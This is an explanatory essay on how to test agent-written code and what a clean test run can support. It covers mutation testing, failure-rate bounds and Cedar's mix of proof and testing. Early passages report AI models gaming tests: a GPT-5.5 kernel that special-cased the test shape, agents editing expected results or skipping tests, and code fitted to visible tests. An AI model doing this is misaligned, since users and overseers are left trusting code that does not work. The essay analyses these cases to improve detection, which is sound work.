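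GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked whether the input had exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, as in the test. If so, it returned the input unchanged. The kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. It computed ReLU correctly for any other shape, so a tester who varied only the shape would have missed the fault. The researchers instead kept the shape and multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the negative inputs exposed the fault.

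On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one model's kernel passed the original test but failed with the new values. Some of these failures were ordinary numerical errors, such as using a variance formula that loses accuracy on larger numbers.

The researchers then looked for shortcuts among the 453 kernels that had passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. Two language models read the code, and both flagged the same six kernels. The researchers judged two to be legitimate and four to be exploits.

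| Task | What the kernel did | Why the tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error over a table | Used the target for the row instead of the column | The average over a billion random entries hardly changed |
| Running product of a row of numbers | Stopped calculating when the product reached 0 | The remaining results were also 0 |
| Scaling a list of features to length 1 | Multiplied by a constant instead of measuring the length | The constant was right unless one group of features was empty |
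| Processing a sequence with a neural network | Started from zeros instead of random values | After 512 steps, the starting values hardly mattered |

When the researchers removed the input code and test settings from the prompts for these tasks, none of the four exploits remained. This result supports hiding the test configuration, but it rests on only four cases. Because models' answers vary between runs, some of the exploits might also have disappeared on a second attempt with that information still in the prompts.

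It is also doubtful that all four were exploits. The running-product kernel is right for any row of ordinary numbers, because a product that reaches 0 stays there. It can be wrong only if NaN or an infinite value comes after that point in the row. Confusing rows with columns may have been a mistake. Hiding the inputs gives a model less to exploit, but there is no obvious reason it would prevent honest mistakes.

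Larger projects show a similar gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it by subtracting an agent's score on hidden tests from its score on the tests it could see. The gap's 90th percentile, the level exceeded in only a tenth of cases, rose by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. SpecBench calls the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the user wanted. But ordinary faults that the visible tests miss would also create a gap, so it doesn't prove that an agent wrote its code just to pass the tests. The size of the gap matters more than its cause to someone deciding whether to trust the visible score.

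Agents sometimes change the tests instead of the program, for example by editing expected results or skipping tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this test-oracle tampering and treats it separately from fitting code to visible tests. In one example of such fitting, an agent working on Carbon, a date library, added a condition to the program because of the settings in a visible test. Making the test files read-only would not have prevented that.

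### Safeguards and their limits

A tester can make the final run more informative by controlling what the agent sees and changes.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| New random inputs after the last repair | Repairs that work only for inputs already tested | Faults the generator cannot reach |
| A second generator kept back until the end | Repairs that fit only the first generator | Faults that neither generator can reach |
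| Tests the agent cannot edit | Deleted tests and altered expected results | Code fitted to visible tests, and errors in the tests |
| Hidden test inputs and settings | Shortcuts based on those details | Accidental faults that the tests miss |

Another compiler written by agents, jcc, shows why repaired programs need testing on new inputs. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports tests of three successive versions on the same 100 Csmith programs. jcc miscompiled six of them at first, but all six passed after repairs to how it handled certain compact data structures. Reusing the programs is a useful regression check, but the final result doesn't support a 3% bound on the failure rate, because the repairs targeted failures in this set. Repairs that worked only for those six programs would have produced the same result, and jcc would still miscompile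 about six of the next 100 random programs. Testing it on 100 new programs would help show whether the repairs work more generally.

A second generator is most useful if it comes from a different source, such as another developer or a collection of real inputs. It stops being independent once the agent sees the failures it finds. KernelBench-Verified warns that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. If the second generator finds a failure, the user will want the program repaired, and the tester will then need a third source of inputs for the final check. Telling the agent only that the program failed would reveal less about the tests.

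If the agent cannot change the tests, any mistakes in them remain unless it can report them to a person, as in Sameni's project. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that corrects weak tests automatically during model training. When a solution passes but other checks suggest that it exploited the tests, a separate agent repairs the tests and leaves the task description unchanged. One of those checks compares different solutions to the same task on generated inputs.

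Across 20 training runs, this method reduced reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. With eight attempts per task, the success rate on separate tests rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The experiment included tasks with deliberate gaps in their specifications, so the 36.9% figure is not an estimate of how often agents exploit tests in everyday use. The method relies on the repairing agent understanding the task, because a wrong correction would become the new standard.

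A tester can use the repairs to decide what to test next. Ten of the 11 bugs in Claude's compiler involved the size or sign of numbers, so the next test could cover integer types systematically instead of drawing another 200,000 random programs. C compilers commonly support signed and unsigned integers of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, which makes 64 ordered pairs of types. A short script could test every arithmetic and comparison operation on each pair, using values near the limits of both types. If Codex had repaired only the cases that YARPGen reached, this test would have a good chance of finding the rest.

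## Deciding what can be claimed about the program

A clean run of the final version means little if the same tests would also pass on a faulty version. To check this, the tester can plant a fault in a copy of the program by making a small change, run the tests on the copy and record whether any test fails, then repeat with other changes. Testers call this mutation testing, and the share of planted faults that the tests detect is the mutation score.

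### Planting faults in the leap-year function

Suppose the agent has repaired the leap-year function. It now returns "leap year" if the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or if it is divisible by 400. The tester makes six altered copies of the function and runs 100 tests on each. Each test draws a year uniformly at random from 1 to 9999 and checks the result against a correct oracle.

| Planted change | Years with a wrong result | Chance that 100 tests detect it |
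|---|---|---|
| Return the opposite answer | 9,999 | 100% |
| Check for 5 instead of 4 | 3,500 | practically 100% |
| Leave out the checks for 100 and 400 | 75 | 53% |
| Treat every century year as an ordinary year | 24 | 21% |
| Check for 800 instead of 400 | 12 | 11% |
| Check for 25 instead of 100 | 0 | 0% |

The last change leaves the function correct for every year, because a year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100. The formula in *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) excludes such equivalent changes from the count. The tests detect an average of 2.9 of the other five changes, a score of 57%.

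Knowing which faults the tests miss is more useful than knowing the score. The three faults that often escape affect only century years, which make up 1% of the draws. If half of the 100 tests use century years, each of the five faults has at least a 99.8% chance of detection. Testing only century years would miss the function that checks for divisibility by 5 instead of 4, because it is right on all of them.

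Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) use planted faults to compare generators in *Etna*. They pair each fault with a property that it breaks, so a miss points to the generator rather than a weak property. A generator succeeds only if it finds the fault in every trial, usually ten trials of up to 60 seconds each. For binary search trees, which store smaller values to the left and larger ones to the right, generating arbitrary trees and discarding the invalid ones finds every fault in an established set. The same method works less well for red-black trees, because their stricter rules make valid trees harder to generate at random.

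An overall score can hide a pattern in the misses that would show a tester which inputs to add. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models, including GPT-5.4, had written for Java functions. Where a missing value was a relevant input, the tests that ran successfully included one only 35% of the time. They included negative numbers 24% of the time where those were relevant, empty inputs 39% of the time, and true-or-false values more than 93% of the time.

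### Why planted faults can mislead

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions: real faults are small departures from a correct program, and tests that detect simple faults also detect more complex ones (*Teralizer*, 2025).

A tester who doesn't know the century rule might plant two faults in the original leap-year function, one that checks divisibility by 5 instead of 4 and one that returns the opposite answer. Tests based on the same incomplete rule would detect both planted faults and score 100%, but they would miss the century fault. The tester couldn't plant a fault by removing the century check, because the function never had one.

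Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared planted and real faults in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, using both a version with a real fault and the corrected version. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests detected more planted faults also tended to detect more real ones, with a correlation of 0.86 across only 13 model settings. Among sets of tests by the same model, the correlation was weak. How well tests detect planted faults may therefore help someone choose a model to write tests, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular set of tests will find a real fault.

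Zhao and colleagues consider the mutation score meaningless when the program may already contain the bug that the tests are supposed to find, which is the usual situation with an agent's code. Mutation testing starts from tests that all pass on the original program, so it excludes the tests that expose the program's own fault and keeps those that require the faulty behaviour. In one example, a faulty method failed to treat the text "abc" as equal to the same text stored in a different form, and a model that had read the method wrote a test requiring the two to be unequal. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) also found that a substantial share of model-written tests enforced a fault.

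Planted faults are often too easy to find. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) found that 76% of the detected planted faults appeared within the first 20 inputs. A fault that affects 1% of inputs would appear that early only 18% of the time, so most of these faults were probably much more common. Detecting them is little evidence that the tests would catch a fault that affects one input in 100,000. Dristi and Dwyer's tool likewise detected every planted difference but missed 8% of the differences between separately written programs.

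Testers also tend to plant only a few faults. Sarkar's tests detected all nine faulty GPU kernels, but Sarkar chose and wrote those kernels. Even if they had been a random sample of natural faults, the result would be compatible with missing up to 28% of natural faults. Sarkar also cites research in which seven fuzzers for machine-learning libraries together caught only 6.5% of real bugs. Those were different tools, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show how much detection rates for planted faults and real bugs can differ.

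Harder faults make the check more informative. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gives a language model the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asks for a faulty version that passes those tests. Each version that passes reveals a weakness in the tests. A tester can also put back natural faults that the agent has already repaired, for example by restoring the 11 faults in Claude's C compiler one at a time and seeing how many a Csmith run detects. Using YARPGen for this would be circular, since it found those faults.

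### From test inputs to actual use

Even if the tests detect every planted fault, a clean run bounds the failure rate only for inputs drawn from the test distribution. The bound for actual use also depends on *q*, the share of real inputs that the generator cannot produce, and *W*, a limit on how much more likely any other input is in use than in testing.

Write *t(x)* for the probability of drawing input *x* in testing and *u(x)* for its probability in use. The failure rate in use is the sum of *u(x)* over the failure region, which has two parts:

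- Inputs that the generator cannot produce add at most *q*, even if the program fails on all of them.
- For every other input, *u(x)* is at most *W* · *t(x)*. The sum of *t(x)* over the failure region is the failure rate in testing, *p*, so these inputs add at most *W* · *p*.

Adding the two parts gives

failure rate in use ≤ *q* + *W* · *p*

After 200,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5 × 10^−5 on *p*. If *W* is 100 and *q* is 1%, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 1.15%. At a million calls a day, that is up to 11,500 failures a day, 10,000 of them from *q*.

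| Situation | *q* | *W* · *p* | Bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 clean tests | 1% | 0.15% | 1.15% |
| Two million clean tests | 1% | 0.015% | 1.015% |
| 200,000 clean tests with a wider generator | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.25% |

Running ten times as many tests barely changes the bound, but widening the generator to cover 90% of the missing inputs reduces it by almost 80%, provided *W* stays at 100.

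The bound assumes that the program fails on every input the generator cannot produce. This worst case can occur. Suppose the tester draws years from 1901 to 2099 and the original leap-year function passes every test. In use, the years are spread evenly from 1900 to 2099. The only year the generator cannot produce is 1900, so *q* is 0.5%, and the function gets that year wrong.

The test results contain no information about *q* or *W*. To estimate *q*, the tester can take a random sample of real inputs and check whether the generator could have produced each one. If it could have produced all 300 inputs in a sample, the rule of three gives a *q* of at most 1%. The bounds on *p* and *q* each have 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90% confidence.

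*W* can be enormous. Suppose a generator draws 32-bit integers evenly, but users leave the field at its default value of 0 in 10% of calls. Zero is then about 430 million times as likely in use as in testing, which makes the bound useless. The tester can fix this by making 10% of the test inputs 0.

If real inputs are available, which is unusual for a new program, the tester can draw half of the test inputs from the same source as future use. Every input is then at least half as likely in testing as in use, so *W* is at most 2 and *q* is zero. With 200,000 clean tests, the bound falls to 0.003%. This requires 100,000 separate real inputs, so repeating 1,000 inputs 100 times is not enough, and future use must resemble the period when the inputs were recorded.

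The bound also assumes an oracle that judges every output correctly. If the oracle detects only half of the failures, the total rises from 1.15% to 1.3%. If it contains the same misreading as the program, there is no bound. Random sampling gives little protection if someone wrote the program to fail on chosen inputs, because they can choose inputs the tests will almost never draw.

### Wording the claim

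A claim about a tested program should let the reader see these assumptions. The following form covers the main ones:

> After [number] repairs, the final version passed [number] new tests. The inputs came from [generator], which excludes [inputs]. The oracle was [property, reference or person], with a tolerance of [amount].

Suppose an agent has rewritten a bank's program for calculating loan interest, and the tester used the old program as the reference. A well-worded claim might be:

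> After three repairs, the final version passed 200,000 new tests on randomly generated fixed-rate loans lasting 1 to 30 years. A test passed if the result was within one cent of the old program's. The tests did not cover variable-rate loans, which make up 1% of the bank's calculations. If the old program is right, and no fixed-rate loan is more than 100 times as likely in use as in testing, at most 1.15% of all calculations are off by more than a cent (95% confidence).

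An overstated claim based on the same tests might be:

> The program passed 200,000 tests and is 99.9985% accurate.

The percentage is 100% minus the 3/*n* bound, so the claim presents a bound as a measurement. It also covers variable-rate loans, which nobody tested. A reader would expect about 15 errors in a million calculations, but the evidence is consistent with as many as 11,500. Because the claim doesn't mention the old program, the reader can't know that any error in that program may remain in the new one.

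The number of repairs matters because passing a test is weaker evidence that a program is correct once the test's result has influenced the program. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models revised their patches using model-written tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed separate tests that the model had not seen. After revision, 251 passed, but 64 of them (25%) failed the separate tests. Revision still raised the number of patches that passed both sets from 179 to 187.

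The test count should include only tests that ran and received a verdict. A test that the system skipped or stopped for taking too long has not passed. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which correcting the software that reads the test logs changed the recorded outcome of 79 patches. In some early research on automatic repair, the program being repaired was the PHP interpreter, and the test set-up used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests. The claim should therefore rest on a record of which tests ran, which version of the program they ran on, and what judged them.

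### Evidence beyond testing

Other kinds of evidence can support a stronger claim, but each narrows a different gap.

| Further evidence | Gap it narrows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Inputs that the tests draw rarely or never | The proved property is wrong or incomplete, or the fault is in code outside the proof |
| Run-time checks | Differences between test inputs and real ones | The check accepts a wrong output |
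| Voting among programs | Mistakes that only one program makes | Most of the programs share a mistake |
| Gradual release with monitoring | Differences between the test and use distributions | Nobody notices the failure, or the input that triggers it has not yet occurred |
| Human review | Wrong or missing requirements | The reviewers overlook the problem or disagree about it |

A proof is the only one of these that covers every input in advance, but someone has to read what it proves. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and used AI systems to help with the proofs. One function decides how much a step of a calculation shrinks its data. An AI system proved that the result never exceeds either a set maximum or the distance to the target size. These are necessary safety limits, but a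 function that always returned 0 would satisfy both. The proofs also apply to the Lean translation, and Klaus and colleagues mention that one translation tool's output is known to differ from the original Rust for certain kinds of code. Lean-zip had a related problem, because its proofs did not cover its archive reader.

A run-time check tests a property on every real output. For instance, a compression program can decompress each new file and compare it with the original before deleting the original. This covers real inputs the generator could never produce, and it turns a silent loss of data into a visible error. It takes extra time on every call, and the program needs something safe to do when the check fails, such as keeping the original.

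Voting also works while the program is in use, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share, as the experiments with agent-written programs showed.

Gradual release means giving the new program a small part of the real work first. If it handles 1% of a million daily calls for 30 days without a failure, the rule of three bounds its failure rate at one in 100,000. Since these are real inputs, the tester no longer needs to estimate *q* or *W*, as long as the first users are typical of the rest. But monitoring detects only failures that a person or an automated check recognises, and a trial in June would miss a fault that occurs only on 29 February. Failures during the release also affect real users.

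Human review is the most direct way to find a requirement that the specification, the program and the tests all lack. It works best alongside tests, since each can correct the other. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, random tests flagged 16 of 257 patches previously labelled correct. Further examination showed that ten of those labels were wrong and the other six flags were false alarms.

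### Cedar

Amazon combines proof with both kinds of testing in Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what in an application, such as who may read a shared list. A fault in the program that applies these rules could give someone access to private data. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote the central parts twice, once as a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean and once as about 15,700 lines of production code in Rust.

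The developers proved several properties of the model, including that Cedar denies a request whenever any rule forbids it, even if another rule permits it. This is proved for every input, but only for the model. To check that the production code matches the model, they run both on the same random rules, data and requests and compare the results. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day, and most cover millions of inputs in that time. The parser, which reads the text of the rules, has no model, so they test it with round-trip properties.

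| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Trying to prove properties of the model | 4 |
| Differential testing of the model and the production code | 10 |
| Property-based testing of the production code | 11 |

The proofs and the tests found different bugs. One of the four bugs that the proofs exposed could make the validator, which checks rules for errors, run forever. The random tests had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely unlikely. Differential testing found a fault in the model, which rejected a valid way of writing internet addresses. None of the proved properties concerned address formats, so the proofs could not have exposed it.

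In another case, the model and the production code measured text length differently, since length can mean the number of bytes or characters. The comparison revealed an unclear requirement, and no proof or further testing could have determined which meaning was right. The developers eventually dropped the feature because it confused users.

The developers also had to examine their generators. One generator reached every line of the code it targeted, but many of its inputs tested only error handling. In a typical run of another generator, 35.5% of the conditions in the rules were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. The developers added a generator of more varied expressions, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

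Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the random tests missed. For three of them, the tests did not produce an input that triggered the bug, in at least two cases because such inputs were too hard to generate. Another three bugs involved malformed rules or data descriptions, which the generators weren't designed to produce. The remaining three were in functions that the tests never called. The last six belong to *q* in the bound above, and running the same tests for longer would not have found them.

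Disselkoen and colleagues suggest that their process could support a dependability case, a collection of different kinds of evidence that a system is correct. Such a case needs a separate claim for each part of Cedar. For the model, the developers can claim that Cedar denies every forbidden request. For the production code, they can claim only that it agreed with the model on the inputs they tested. Testing a million independent inputs without finding a disagreement would bound the rate of disagreement at three in a million. But the fuzzer is coverage-guided, so its inputs aren't independent and this bound doesn't strictly apply.

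A proof about the Rust code itself would close this gap. In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues considered the available tools too limited for such a proof. Work by Klaus and colleagues suggests that these proofs are now feasible for some small functions, although people still had to decide what to prove.
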